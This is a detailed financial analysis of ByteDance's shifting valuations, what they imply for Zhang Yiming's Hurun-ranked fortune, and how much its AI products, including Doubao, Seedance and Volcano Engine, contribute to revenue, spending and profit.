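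Funds have to report to their own investors an estimated value, called a mark, for each holding. SoftBank's Vision Fund marked ByteDance above $400 billion in December 2024, partly because of Doubao's potential, according to The Standard's *TikTok owner ByteDance is tech darling again with US400 billion plus valuation*. Fidelity's mark was above $410 billion and T. Rowe Price's above $450 billion. SoftBank's mark is the clearest case of an investor citing AI as a reason for a higher valuation, but it came about eight months before the snapshot date for Hurun's *2025* list.

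Zhang's fortune on the 2025 list implies a valuation of $326 billion. Hurun therefore seems to have valued ByteDance lower than all three funds already had, and some of the 2026 gain may reflect Hurun catching up with them. If Hurun had used $400 billion, Zhang would have had about CNY 576 billion and ranked first, ahead of Zhong Shanshan.

### The prices since mid-2025

The original reports of ByteDance's highest valuations are more tentative than later accounts, such as 钛媒体's November 2026 commentary *字节跳动4000亿估值回购*. The commentary says that the American investment firm General Atlantic sold ByteDance shares in February at a valuation of $550 billion, and that private trading valued the company at more than $600 billion by June.

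Two unnamed people gave the $550 billion figure to the Reuters reporters Wang and Wu. On February 25, 2026, General Atlantic was still arranging the sale of its stake, which it hoped to close in March. It was selling because some of its funds were nearing the end of their lives. The firm already valued its stake as if ByteDance as a whole were worth $550 billion, and one of the two people thought it sensible for the firm to expect no less from a buyer. The figure was therefore the seller's own estimate, and no buyer had yet paid it. The estimate was well informed, however, because General Atlantic's chief executive, Bill Ford, sits on ByteDance's board.

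The June figure comes from a Nikkei Asia column by Henny Sender, which 凤凰网 summarised. Sender put ByteDance's private-market valuation above $600 billion and quoted a Bank of America banker who thought $1 trillion entirely possible. The summary mentions no particular sale. The figure may date from April, when a founding member of ByteDance was trying to sell about $900 million of shares. DigitalToday, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the seller first asked for a price based on a $550 billion valuation, then raised it to more than $600 billion as buyers competed. The deal was not final. Augment's *ByteDance reportable trades near $600B without an IPO* cites even higher quotes in June, near $900 billion. Augment, which runs a marketplace for private shares, describes those quotes as thin, so they deserve little weight.

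Other investors were using much lower valuations. In early 2026 Ramaswamy and Yang, reporters at The Information, put ByteDance at around $330 billion on the secondary market, using data from Caplight, a firm that tracks private share trades. They compared this with the $480 billion valuation that Chinese investors had paid in November. Wang and Wu reported that the Chinese venture firm HSG was meanwhile raising a continuation fund, which takes over shares from a firm's older funds, at a ByteDance valuation of $350 billion to $370 billion. Valuations of ByteDance thus ranged from $330 billion to $550 billion within about two months, depending on the buyer and seller.

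The table also includes two private-market valuations from KrASIA's *General Atlantic sells ByteDance stake*, one for the second quarter of 2025 and one for December 2025. The $380 billion valuation is calculated from the share price.

| Date | Valuation | What it is based on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $400 billion | Private-market valuation |
| August 2025 | More than $330 billion | Staff buyback at $200.41 a share |
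| November 19, 2025 | $480 billion | Capital Today's purchase |
| December 2025 | $500 billion | Private-market valuation |
| January 2026 | $350–370 billion | HSG's continuation fund |
| Early 2026 | About $330 billion | Caplight's secondary-market data |
| February 25, 2026 | $550 billion | General Atlantic's planned sale |
| April 2026 | More than $600 billion | Founding member's asking price |
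| April 2026 | About $380 billion | ByteDance's staff price of $229.50 a share |
| June 22, 2026 | More than $600 billion | Nikkei Asia column |
| June 25, 2026 | $485 billion | Hurun's Global Unicorn Index |
| September 1, 2026 | About $491 billion | Hurun's China Rich List |
| September 2, 2026 | About $400 billion | ByteDance's staff price of $241.35 a share |
| November 13, 2026 | About $400 billion | Investor buyback at $241.35 a share |

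The November buyback is for up to $6 billion of shares. The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation* first reported it, citing a letter to shareholders, and said the valuation was 20% higher than in the previous year's buyback.

### Zhang's fortune at each price

These figures assume that Zhang owns 20.3% of ByteDance and that the exchange rate is 6.72 yuan to the dollar. The gain is measured from his wealth of 470 billion yuan on Hurun's 2025 list.

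| Valuation | Basis | Zhang's fortune | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $380 billion | Staff price from April 2026 | $77 billion (CNY 518 billion) | 10% |
| $400 billion | November 2026 buyback | $81 billion (CNY 546 billion) | 16% |
| $480 billion | Capital Today's purchase | $97 billion (CNY 655 billion) | 39% |
| $491 billion | Hurun | $100 billion (CNY 670 billion) | 43% |
| $550 billion | General Atlantic's planned sale | $112 billion (CNY 750 billion) | 60% |
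| $600 billion | April 2026 asking price | $122 billion (CNY 818 billion) | 74% |

The size of Zhang's gain depends heavily on which price you believe.

Hurun's implied valuation of ByteDance also went from about 1% below the company's buyback valuation in 2025, at $326 billion, to 23% above the latest one in 2026, at $491 billion. If Hurun had used the latest buyback valuation of $400 billion in 2026, Zhang would have gained about CNY 76 billion. The other CNY 124 billion, more than 60% of his gain, comes from Hurun's 2026 valuation being higher than ByteDance's own.

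This looks like a change of method but may not be one. Hurun's 2026 figure is close to the $480 billion valuation at which Capital Today bought shares, the highest in the table from a sale that had clearly gone through. At the exchange rate Hurun used in June, $480 billion converts to CNY 3.26 trillion, which rounds to CNY 3.3 trillion. Hurun may simply have relied on the best evidence from an actual purchase. But its January 2026 list, two months after that sale, implied a valuation of only $389 billion, so the match could be a coincidence.

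Hurun's growth rate also looks reasonable when compared with the growth in private-market figures. ByteDance's valuation rose from $400 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to an asking price of $600 billion a year later. The increase was 50% in dollars, or about 42% in yuan, which almost matches Zhang's 43% gain. This would mean that Hurun undervalued ByteDance by a similar proportion in both years but got the growth right. However, no one is known to have paid the $600 billion asking price, and the $400 billion figure may come from investment funds' own valuations of their stakes.

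The buyback prices also suggest that Zhang's stake did not shrink. Dividing each buyback valuation by its share price gives about 1.65 billion shares in both 2025 and 2026. ByteDance would have had to increase that total by about 12% to dilute Zhang from 22.8% to 20.3%. With a flat share count, his stake could have fallen that far only if he sold shares, which would have left him with a lot of cash that Hurun should have counted.

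### Is the buyback price too low?

Hurun's defenders could reply that ByteDance deliberately prices its buybacks conservatively. 钛媒体's commentary argues that AI spending is reducing the company's profit margin, so it sets a modest official price to keep shareholders from expecting too much. The commentary attributes the higher quotes to scarcity and buyers' fear of missing out. The March 2025 buyback also valued ByteDance below investors' estimates, at $312 billion when SoftBank, Fidelity and T. Rowe Price all valued it above $400 billion, according to The Standard's *ByteDance to buy back US staff shares at US312b valuation*.

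This is a good reason to doubt that ByteDance is worth only $400 billion, but a weaker reason to doubt the 20% growth. If ByteDance always offered a fifth less than the market price, its buyback price would still rise by 50% whenever the market price did. The 20% understates growth only if the discount widened. On the private-market figures it did, from about 18% in 2025 ($330 billion against $400 billion) to about 33% in 2026 ($400 billion against $600 billion).

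ByteDance's buyback price has sometimes been higher than the price outside investors would pay. Yurieff reported in *ByteDance Increases Share Price in Latest Employee Buyback* that in 2024 the company offered staff about $181 a share, which valued it at roughly $300 billion, while secondary trades valued it at close to $230 billion. The secondary valuation had fallen to $215 billion by January 2025, according to the research firm Sacra. The buyback price seems to change slowly in both directions, so it is probably too low after a rapid rise in outside valuations like the one in 2026, but that doesn't tell us how much of the rise will last.

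The investor buyback came two weeks after Hurun published its list, but this timing does little to defend Hurun's figure. 凤凰网 reported on September 2, one day after the snapshot date, that ByteDance had just raised its staff price from $229.50 to $241.35. The price had been $200.41 in April. (Another report gives $235.50 for June, which doesn't fit this account.) ByteDance's own price on the snapshot date was therefore probably a little lower than in November, and would give Zhang a gain of about 10%.

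Outside prices may also have fallen by September, when investors might have offered less than the $600 billion they would have paid for ByteDance in April. In July, *Will share buy-backs help Chinese big tech companies rescue battered valuations?* (Cao, 2026) described Tencent, Alibaba and other listed technology companies buying their own shares after prices had hit alarming lows. The table has no outside sale after June to show whether ByteDance's price fell too.

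### The AI tracking shares

These prices are all for ByteDance as a whole. ByteDance has also created shares whose value follows its AI business alone, and their price would be a more direct test of Hoogewerf's claim. The November letter sets out a plan to offer 300 million of these shares to staff in the AI division, according to The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation* (2026), which gives no price for them.

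In October 2025 Seed, the division that builds ByteDance's AI models, started issuing "Doubao shares" (豆包股), virtual shares tied to the business around those models. ByteDance first bought some back on April 15, 2026, at $13.08 each, and raised the price to $14.85 in June, according to 凤凰网's *消息称字节Seed豆包股价格升至14.85美元* (2026). By the end of August the price was $17.02. 凤凰网's *字节调整豆包股价格至17.02美元，并开启现金兑换豆包股窗口* (2026) adds that the scheme mainly covers Seed's model teams and the people who work on the Doubao app, some of whom can swap 20% to 30% of their pay package for the shares.

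The 300 million tracking shares may well be Doubao shares, though The Business Times doesn't identify them. If so, they would be worth about $5.1 billion at the August price. That doesn't give a value for the AI business, because the total number of Doubao shares is unknown. The business would be worth $51 billion if 300 million were 10% of the total, or $170 billion if they were 3%.

The growth in the price is more informative. Benzinga's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Is Reportedly Offering AI Staff A Sweet Deal* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the units were priced at $13 in May, up nearly 30% since the previous year, so they must have started at a little over $10. By the end of August they had gained close to 70%. ByteDance's ordinary share price rose 20% between August 2025 and September 2026. By the company's own valuations, its AI business has therefore been gaining value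 much faster than the rest.

This supports the direction of Hoogewerf's claim, but the size of AI's contribution depends on how much the AI business was worth to begin with. ByteDance's own valuation rose by about $70 billion between the two buybacks. If AI accounted for nine tenths of that, or $63 billion, and its value grew 70%, the AI business was worth about $90 billion in late 2025, more than a quarter of the whole company. That is possible, but nothing published confirms it. ByteDance also sets the price of Doubao shares, and a rising price helps it keep engineers that competitors want to hire.

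### The deadline for a listing or an exit

In the letter to shareholders, ByteDance also proposes a change that affects what outside investors' shares are worth. It currently has a deadline to either go public or give these investors the right to sell back their entire stakes. ByteDance wants to postpone the deadline by four years, to December 11, 2030, according to The Business Times, so the current deadline is in December 2026.

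ByteDance was never likely to list in time to meet the current deadline. Its board concluded at an early May meeting that the company would not go public soon, according to Sender's column. Someone with direct knowledge of the board's thinking asked why Zhang would want a listing when the valuation was only going to rise.

If ByteDance let investors sell back all their shares at a $400 billion valuation, it would pay $40 billion for every tenth of the company they returned. That is twice its reported profit for the first half of 2026 and more than the roughly $30 billion it recently borrowed from banks. The $6 billion buyback covers only 1.5% of the company. It lets some investors sell part of their stakes at a price ByteDance chooses, while the rest wait.

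A longer wait normally makes shares worth less, because investors can't be sure when they will get their money or at what price. This is another reason to value ByteDance's shares, including Zhang's, cautiously. If ByteDance gets the extension and uses all of it, Hurun will have to estimate his fortune from private prices for four more lists.

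## Which AI products bring ByteDance users and revenue?

ByteDance's AI products earn about $4 billion a year, roughly half of it from Seedance, a video-generation service. Doubao, the assistant Hoogewerf mentioned when he credited AI with Zhang's gain, has by far the most users, but it earned less than CNY 1 million a day in the first half of 2026.

Stanciuc (2026), in *ByteDance tops China's AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao*, took the $4 billion AI revenue figure from the South China Morning Post and called it the largest any Chinese firm had publicly claimed. Li (2026), in *ByteDance merges Lark with Doubao after AI revenue hits US$4B run rate*, described it as an annualised run rate, which is a projection of recent revenue over a full year. A business that earns $1 million in June and $2 million in July has a run rate of $24 million at the end of July, because July's revenue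 is multiplied by twelve. When revenue is growing this fast, the run rate is well above actual revenue over the past twelve months.

In November, EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* gave the same $4 billion figure for ByteDance and $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. It names no source for the estimate, and the ByteDance figure includes cloud computing and related businesses, so revenue from AI models alone may be lower. The figure is also unchanged from July, which suggests that it was reused.

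At the July rate, ByteDance's AI products bring in $4 billion a year, or $2 billion per half-year. That is less than 2% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, which was about $120 billion based on figures in The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Revenue was about $28 billion higher than in the first half of 2025, and AI products would account for only about 7% of that growth even if all their sales were new.

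Under the earlier reading of "almost all", AI added about $130 billion to ByteDance's valuation in a year. That is more than 30 times the AI products' annual revenue, while Hurun values ByteDance as a whole at about twice its revenue. To justify that increase, an investor would have to expect AI revenue to grow many times over, or expect AI to raise revenue from ByteDance's other businesses, mainly advertising.

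### Doubao

The research firm QuestMobile counted 157 million monthly Doubao users in August 2025 and 419 million in September 2026. The second figure is 138 million more than the next two AI apps in China combined, as 巴九灵 noted. Daily users passed 100 million in December 2025, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Doubao reaches 100M DAU with minimal marketing spend* (2025), and had passed 200 million by mid-2026. About half of Doubao's monthly users therefore open it on any given day.

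ByteDance spent less on marketing Doubao than on any of its other products that have reached 100 million daily users, insiders told TechNode. One reason is that Douyin and the news app Toutiao sent people to it. Because part of its audience came through this older business, it is harder to say how much of Doubao's value comes from AI.

The best account of Doubao's income is a report by the Chinese news outlet LatePost, summarised in the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *字節跳動丨豆包傳每日收入不足百萬 重心轉企業服務* (2026). Doubao brought in less than CNY 1 million a day, which is at most CNY 365 million ($54 million) a year, or half a fen per user per day. Most of this was ByteDance's commission on the goods users bought through Doubao, about CNY 10 million worth a day, so advertising can't have brought in much. LatePost put the computing cost at tens of millions of yuan a day.

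ByteDance has since started charging for part of the service. In early May, Doubao's page in Apple's app store listed three paid plans at CNY 68, CNY 200 and CNY 500 a month, with a free basic version for simple needs, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Plans Subscriptions for AI Chatbot Doubao* (2026). Cheng's *Doubao prepares paid subscriptions as ByteDance seeks AI returns* gave yearly prices of CNY 688, CNY 2,048 and CNY 5,088. Doubao's main rivals in China, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao, were both free, according to a post on the investor platform Futu.

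Doubao lost 6.1 million active users after the plan was announced, according to *China* (2026), an article on the German site FinanzNachrichten. That was less than 2% of its users, and the September count suggests that Doubao soon made up the loss. It is unclear whether many people will pay. As an illustration, if 1% of the 419 million users took the cheapest plan, they would bring in about CNY 3.4 billion ($510 million) a year, more than nine times what Doubao earned before. But people who can get Qwen for free have little reason to subscribe unless Doubao does something that Qwen can't.

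A Hurun brand ranking valued the Doubao name at CNY 8.5 billion and the Douyin name at CNY 300 billion, 35 times as much and level with WeChat, the Shanghai Municipal Government reported. Neither figure should be used as the value of a business. Douyin's brand value is only 9% of Hurun's valuation of ByteDance, yet around 70% of ByteDance's revenue comes from China, where Douyin is its main product.

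#### Selling Doubao to offices

ByteDance has been turning towards paying customers. LatePost traced the change to a visit senior ByteDance executives made to Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. On July 30, ByteDance announced that it was breaking up Feishu, its workplace app (Lark outside China). The product team joined Doubao and the sales and support staff joined Volcano Engine, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (July 31)* (2026). In September, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026), citing LatePost, reported that ByteDance was also cutting a Doubao consumer team of roughly 50 people by about half.

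The main result so far is Doubao Work, which ByteDance launched on August 25. It combines Feishu with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao* (2026). By November it had more than 8 million daily users. ByteDance put the product's annual recurring revenue from businesses at over CNY 2 billion ($300 million), according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge*. That is more than five times what the Doubao app was earning, although the app had 25 times as many users. Tencent's rival product, WorkBuddy, had more than 10 million daily users and annualised revenue above $500 million.

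The CNY 2 billion may slightly overstate Doubao Work's new revenue. ByteDance built the product on Feishu, which already had paying customers, and some of the revenue may have moved over with them. Doubao Work also appeared too late to have caused Zhang's gain, one week before Hurun's snapshot date and two months after Hurun had valued ByteDance at CNY 3.3 trillion.

### Volcano Engine

Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, rents out computing power and sells access to the company's AI models (known in the industry as model-as-a-service). For example, a bank can offer a help-desk chatbot without having its own model. The bank's software sends each customer's question to Volcano Engine, where a model writes the answer. Volcano Engine charges for the number of tokens in both, which are fragments of text such as short words or pieces of longer ones. Video models use the same kind of metering,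 though customers usually think in seconds of video.

ByteDance reports token volumes often, and they have grown very fast:

| Date | Tokens per day |
| --- | --- |
| December 2025 | More than 50 trillion |
| March 2026 | More than 120 trillion |
| June 2026 | 180 trillion |

The March figure comes from TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026), Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, announced the June figure at a company conference and said it was more than ten times the level a year earlier. He attributed the growth up to March mainly to AI video and agents.

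Token volume is a poor guide to revenue, though. The totals cover ByteDance's whole family of Doubao models, so they probably include the tokens that 200 million people a day use for free in the Doubao app. Spread over 180 trillion tokens a day, $4 billion a year is about CNY 0.4 per million tokens. Token use by businesses that buy access may also be growing at a different rate from the total. A person close to Volcano Engine told the technology news outlet 36Kr that its daily volume was rising by nearly 40% a month, but the increase in the total from 120 trillion to 180 trillion over three months is about 14% a month. The faster rate may describe outside customers only.

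Volcano Engine has 49.5% of China's market for model access on public clouds and more than 1.1 million corporate and individual developers, according to *豆包2.1杀到生产现场* (纪, 2026). By March, 140 companies had each used more than a trillion tokens in total, up from 100 at the end of 2025.

Such a large share brought in surprisingly little revenue in 2025. After DeepSeek released R1 early that year, prices for text models collapsed, and customers could pick the cheapest good model. Volcano Engine's 2025 revenue from model access was around CNY 1.5 billion ($221 million), according to Cheng in *ByteDance raises Volcano Engine’s MaaS revenue target on Seedance 2.0 growth*, a translation of 36Kr's reporting. At the end of 2025, its target for 2026 was CNY 10 billion. Managers raised the target almost every month, and by April it was CNY 15 billion, ten times the 2025 revenue.

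The April target converts to $2.2 billion, well below the $4 billion reported in July. Both figures can be right, because the target covers a calendar year that started slowly, while the $4 billion projects a later, higher monthly rate. The $4 billion may also include things the target leaves out, such as ordinary cloud services.

Coding has brought Volcano Engine little extra revenue because ByteDance's models weren't good enough at it, though businesses would pay more for coding than for any other use of its text models. Programmers will pay for a better model, so prices for coding models have held up. The Chinese developer Zhipu raised its prices by about 83% in the first quarter of 2026 and still saw usage grow 400%, its chief executive said on an earnings call.

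Volcano Engine also sells AI for car dashboards, such as voice assistants. The market researcher IDC put the Chinese market for these products at CNY 710 million in the first half of 2026 and ranked Volcano Engine first with a 45% share, according to Gasgoo's *ByteDance Adds New Revenue Stream! Volcano Engine Tops AI Cockpit Rankings* (2026). That share is worth about CNY 320 million over six months, an amount Seedance earns in about ten days.

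### Seedance

Seedance generates video clips from text, images, audio or other video. ByteDance released version 2.0 on February 10, 2026, and it became the company's first AI model to earn a lot of money. Cheng's *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race*, also based on 36Kr's reporting, gives the fullest account.

Consumers were the first to pay for Seedance 2.0, a video model that ByteDance added to Doubao, to its video editor CapCut and to Dreamina, an app for making images and video, during the Lunar New Year holiday. Users waited up to ten hours for a clip of 12 to 15 seconds, but Dreamina subscribers who bought credits could skip the queue. A strategy employee at another large company estimated Dreamina's revenue at CNY 140 million in March and CNY 210 million to CNY 220 million in April, nearly all from Seedance. ByteDance later offered the model to paying CapCut users in regions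 including Southeast Asia, Latin America, Japan and the United States, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Businesses now provide most of the revenue. From April, Volcano Engine sold the full version only to customers who signed a yearly contract for at least CNY 10 million. Most of them made short dramas, series with episodes a few minutes long that are watched on phones. Zhou Zhipeng, co-founder of the production company Small Design, had bought nothing from Volcano Engine despite more than a year of sales pitches. He worried that a better model would come out after he had committed his budget, but he signed and expected to spend two or three times the minimum. At the official price, 720p video costs about CNY 1 per second, nearly double what Chinese rivals charged for models of the same generation.

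Seedance was bringing in more than CNY 1 billion a month by about June, according to 36Kr's sources at several large technology companies. LatePost put its revenue at about $2 billion a year. The two figures are close enough to support each other, but both come from unnamed sources. Tan Dai confirmed on the record that Seedance accounted for more than half of Volcano Engine's model-access revenue in 2026.

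By LatePost's figures, serving the model costs about CNY 3 for every CNY 10 of sales, which leaves a gross margin of 70%. Some in the industry guessed 90%, but Tan Dai said the margin isn't that high. It still looks like a good business, and LatePost noted that its revenue nearly covered Doubao's computing bill.

LatePost also reported in June that Seedance's growth had recently slowed, but later reports suggest otherwise. Overseas customers now provide half of Seedance's revenue, and overseas revenue grew nearly fivefold in six months, according to TechNode's *Overseas markets reportedly account for half of Seedance revenue* (2026). If sales in China stayed flat over those six months, total revenue rose by about two thirds, to around CNY 1.7 billion a month. 李 (2026), in *Seedance海外收入占比已达50% 腾讯位列Seedance中国区客户前三*, reported the same percentages from a person close to Volcano Engine. TechNode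 was summarising a 36Kr report published on the same day as 李's, with the same details, so the two may well share a source.

Within China, Tencent is among Seedance's three largest customers and the video site Bilibili is in the top ten. Tencent competes with ByteDance in nearly everything and has its own AI models, so the fact that it buys Seedance is good evidence that Seedance is better than the alternatives. But Tencent is also likely to leave when a rival model catches up. Kuaishou's Kling once had nearly 80% of the video-generation market, by one marketing executive's estimate, and lost its lead to Seedance within months.

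Copyright is another risk. 36Kr's sources said the Seedance team used almost no Douyin videos for training and instead bought large amounts of film and television and recorded footage from video games. Owning a copy of a film doesn't automatically give a company the right to train a model on it or to sell clips that resemble it, and the rules differ between countries. A dispute with a film studio could do the most damage abroad, where Seedance has been growing fastest. Volcano Engine already restricts one legally sensitive feature, the licensed use of real people's likenesses, to customers with large contracts.

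Seedance explains less of Zhang's 43% gain than its revenue suggests, because version 2.0 came late and earlier versions sold badly. Capital Today bid for ByteDance shares at a $480 billion valuation in November 2025, and Zhang had gained CNY 80 billion by mid-January 2026, both before version 2.0 existed. ByteDance's model-access business was then earning about $220 million a year, so investors who bid up the shares because of AI were paying for Doubao's users and for what they expected ByteDance to build. Seedance can help explain only the increase between February and June 2026.

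### AI inside Douyin and TikTok

AI also raises revenue that ByteDance counts as advertising or shopping. When someone opens Douyin or TikTok, software predicts how likely that person is to watch, like or share each candidate video, and shows the ones that score highest. More accurate predictions keep people watching longer, which lets ByteDance show more advertisements.

A similar prediction decides which advertisement to show. Suppose an advertiser pays CNY 2 for each click and 1% of viewers click. A thousand views then earn CNY 20. If a better model finds viewers who are more interested and 1.1% of them click, the same thousand views earn CNY 22. AI produced the extra CNY 2, but ByteDance records all CNY 22 as advertising revenue without listing the extra separately.

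ByteDance's revenue is about $240 billion a year, so if small improvements of this kind raised it by 1.7%, they would bring in as much as all its AI products together. AI could easily contribute more revenue through these improvements than through its AI products.

ByteDance could measure this by leaving some users on an older system and comparing what the two groups spend. Outsiders can't, because revenue also rises when more people join, when advertisers have more money or when TikTok opens shops in another country. Even ByteDance's test wouldn't settle which improvements count as the AI Hoogewerf meant.

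Short dramas are the best-documented case of AI bringing revenue to ByteDance's other businesses. A studio pays Volcano Engine to use Seedance, then publishes the resulting drama on Douyin or on Hongguo, ByteDance's short-drama app. ByteDance earns money from the advertisements viewers see, and the studio may also pay to promote the drama. Hongguo encourages this by giving realistic AI dramas a revenue-sharing multiplier of 60 to 80, compared with 40 for ordinary live-action ones. It had 168 million daily users in July 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to 巴九灵. AI dramas probably contributed to that growth, but Hongguo was already popular for dramas with human actors.

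Some of the money Hongguo pays studios returns to ByteDance, because the studios spend part of their revenue share on Seedance. Volcano Engine also charges other ByteDance businesses, such as CapCut and Hongguo, full price, so some of Seedance's revenue may come from within the company. These internal payments cancel out in ByteDance's overall accounts, but they could still be included in the figures that people close to Volcano Engine give to reporters.

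For these reasons, ByteDance's revenue can't be split exactly between AI and everything else. Counting only sales of AI products understates AI's share, and nobody outside ByteDance can tell by how much.

### Seed and Zhang's role

Kathy Xu, the founder of Capital Today, said on a podcast that Zhang gives 50% of his time to Seed, the research division behind Doubao's models and Seedance, even though Douyin is such a big business. 钛媒体's *张一鸣为什么把50%的时间给了Seed？* reported the remark in August 2026. Xu cited Zhang as an example while trying to persuade the head of a robotics company to leave daily management to others and concentrate on technology.

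Xu bought into ByteDance at a high price in November 2025, so she benefits if other investors believe that its founder is devoted to AI. The figure is also a round number from a piece of friendly advice, not a measurement. But other reporting supports the general point. According to Cheng's account of Seedance, from mid-2024 ByteDance kept a list of a few hundred leading AI researchers worldwide and offered them pay outside its normal salary system, and Zhang met many of them himself. Wu Yonghui, a former research vice-president at Google DeepMind, joined in 2025 and now leads Seed.

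Seedance is a result of this change. ByteDance previously had two teams training video models, and both fell behind Kling after a poor design choice. When one team's leader left for Apple at the end of 2024, ByteDance combined the work under Zeng Yan, a young researcher who had joined straight from university. Zeng wanted to train a model with at least 200 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), while some colleagues thought 100 billion was safer. Seed's leaders backed Zeng and found the computing power. The core team has only about a dozen algorithm engineers, but more than 1,000 people evaluate data for it.

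ByteDance's Seed team created four new departments in August 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026). One handles data for the first stage of training, and another works on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The other two adapt finished models, one for business tasks and agents and the other for conversations with consumers. This split fits the company's wider turn to paying customers. In September the chief executive, Liang Rubo, said ByteDance would put more resources into the enterprise market because agents were becoming practical, according to Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature*. ByteDance was also in early discussions about a model with more than 5 trillion parameters.

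A ByteDance employee told 36Kr that the company wants almost all its models to reach the global top tier. By mid-2026 it had done so in video. Seedance 2.0 ranked first in the Video Arena run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, with a score of 1,269 on the Elo system, which is also used to rank chess players. It was second in the world by market share, behind Veo, which had nearly half the market. ByteDance had released version 2.5 by early August.

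Seed's language models ranked lower. Many in the industry didn't consider them among China's best until mid-2025, and they still trailed the leading models from Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek in coding when Doubao 2.1 came out in June 2026. 钛媒体's commentator thought ByteDance had spent the first half of the year following other companies' ideas about agents and office tools, and that Zhang was betting on better underlying models to win users back later. If so, much of what investors are paying for in Seed depends on models it hasn't built yet.

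### Revenue, users and expectations

The first six rows of this table include sizable revenue figures, while the last three mainly have user numbers or expectations. Adding the rows up would count some revenue twice because they overlap. For example, Seedance is part of Volcano Engine's model access.

| Product | Latest users or volume | Revenue | Where the revenue figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
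| All AI products | – | About $4 billion a year (July 2026 run rate) | South China Morning Post, via Stanciuc |
| Volcano Engine model access | 180 trillion tokens a day, including ByteDance's own apps | CNY 1.5 billion in 2025; target of CNY 15 billion for 2026 | 36Kr, via Cheng |
| Seedance | Second worldwide by market share | More than CNY 1 billion a month | Unnamed sources, via Cheng |
| Dreamina | – | CNY 210–220 million in April 2026 | Estimate by an employee of another company, via Cheng |
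| Doubao Work | More than 8 million daily users | More than CNY 2 billion a year | ByteDance, via Yicai Global |
| AI for car dashboards | 45% of the Chinese market | About CNY 320 million in the first half of 2026 | Calculated from IDC's figures in Gasgoo |
| Doubao app | 419 million monthly users | Less than CNY 1 million a day before paid plans | LatePost, via the Hong Kong Economic Journal |
| AI in Douyin, TikTok and Hongguo | Hongguo alone has 168 million daily users | Part of advertising and shopping revenue | No separate figure |
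| Seed's future models | – | None yet | – |

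## What does ByteDance spend on AI, and what has that done to profit?

ByteDance has discussed capital spending of $30 billion to $70 billion for 2026, most of it on data centres and chips for AI. Its net profit fell slightly in the first half of the year, to about $20 billion, although revenue rose about 30% to $120 billion. If profit had grown as fast as revenue, it would have been $6 billion to $9 billion higher. AI spending is probably the main reason it wasn't, but nobody outside the company can say how much of the gap it explains.

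All the first-half figures come from one report by The Information, which cited three people who knew the results. ByteDance did not comment, according to 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). Other outlets, including TechNode in *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026), have repeated the numbers without confirming them. The Information said only that profit fell by a single-digit percentage, so profit in the first half of 2025 was between about $20 billion and $22 billion.

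### Three versions of 2025 profit

News reports disagree on whether ByteDance's profit rose or fell in 2025. 董's *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元*, the fullest summary of The Information's reporting, put net profit up 27% to $42 billion and revenue up 29% to about $200 billion. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) put profit at roughly $50 billion. But Yang's *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges* reported a fall of more than 70%, citing a person familiar with the matter.

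The 70% fall is in net profit under International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), the accounting rules used in most countries outside the United States. Li Liang, a vice-president at ByteDance's Douyin Group, responded that the figure also reflected changes in preferred stock and the cost of options, according to The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending*. He said revenue and profit both grew when those items were excluded.

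Preferred stock can greatly distort reported profit. Investors in private companies often hold preferred shares that entitle them to their money back in some circumstances, and IFRS can treat these shares as debt. When the company's valuation rises, the debt grows, and the company records the increase as a loss. If the shares rise in value from $60 billion to $75 billion, for example, reported profit falls by $15 billion, though the company has paid out no money. ByteDance's rising valuation, which made Zhang richer, may therefore also have caused part of the 70% fall in profit.

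The $42 billion is the best figure to compare with the first half of 2026, since both come from The Information and both exclude, or seem to exclude, these swings. It also fits Sacra's 2024 figures, because 27% growth on $33 billion is $42 billion. Sacra's estimate for 2025 is closer to Bloomberg's and includes about $40 billion of profit in the first three quarters. A full-year total of $42 billion would leave only $2 billion for the fourth quarter, so the two totals probably use different measures of profit.

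| Period | Revenue | Profit | Margin | Measure and source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $155 billion | $33 billion | 21% | Net profit, Sacra |
| 2025 | About $200 billion | $42 billion | 21% | Net profit, The Information via 董 |
| 2025 | $186 billion | About $50 billion | 27% | Net profit, Sacra's estimate |
| 2025 | – | About $50 billion | – | "Profit", Bloomberg |
| 2025 | – | Down more than 70% | – | Net profit under IFRS, The Standard |
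| First half of 2026 | About $120 billion | About $20 billion | 16.7% | Net profit, The Information |

The margin, or profit as a share of revenue, was 26% in 2023, 21% in 2024 and 16.7% in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网. On The Information's figures, it was still 21% in 2025, but fell from 22–24% in the first half of that year to 19–20% in the second, so the latest decline began in mid-2025. This fits Yang's report that ByteDance spent heavily on AI chips, model development and computing in the second half.

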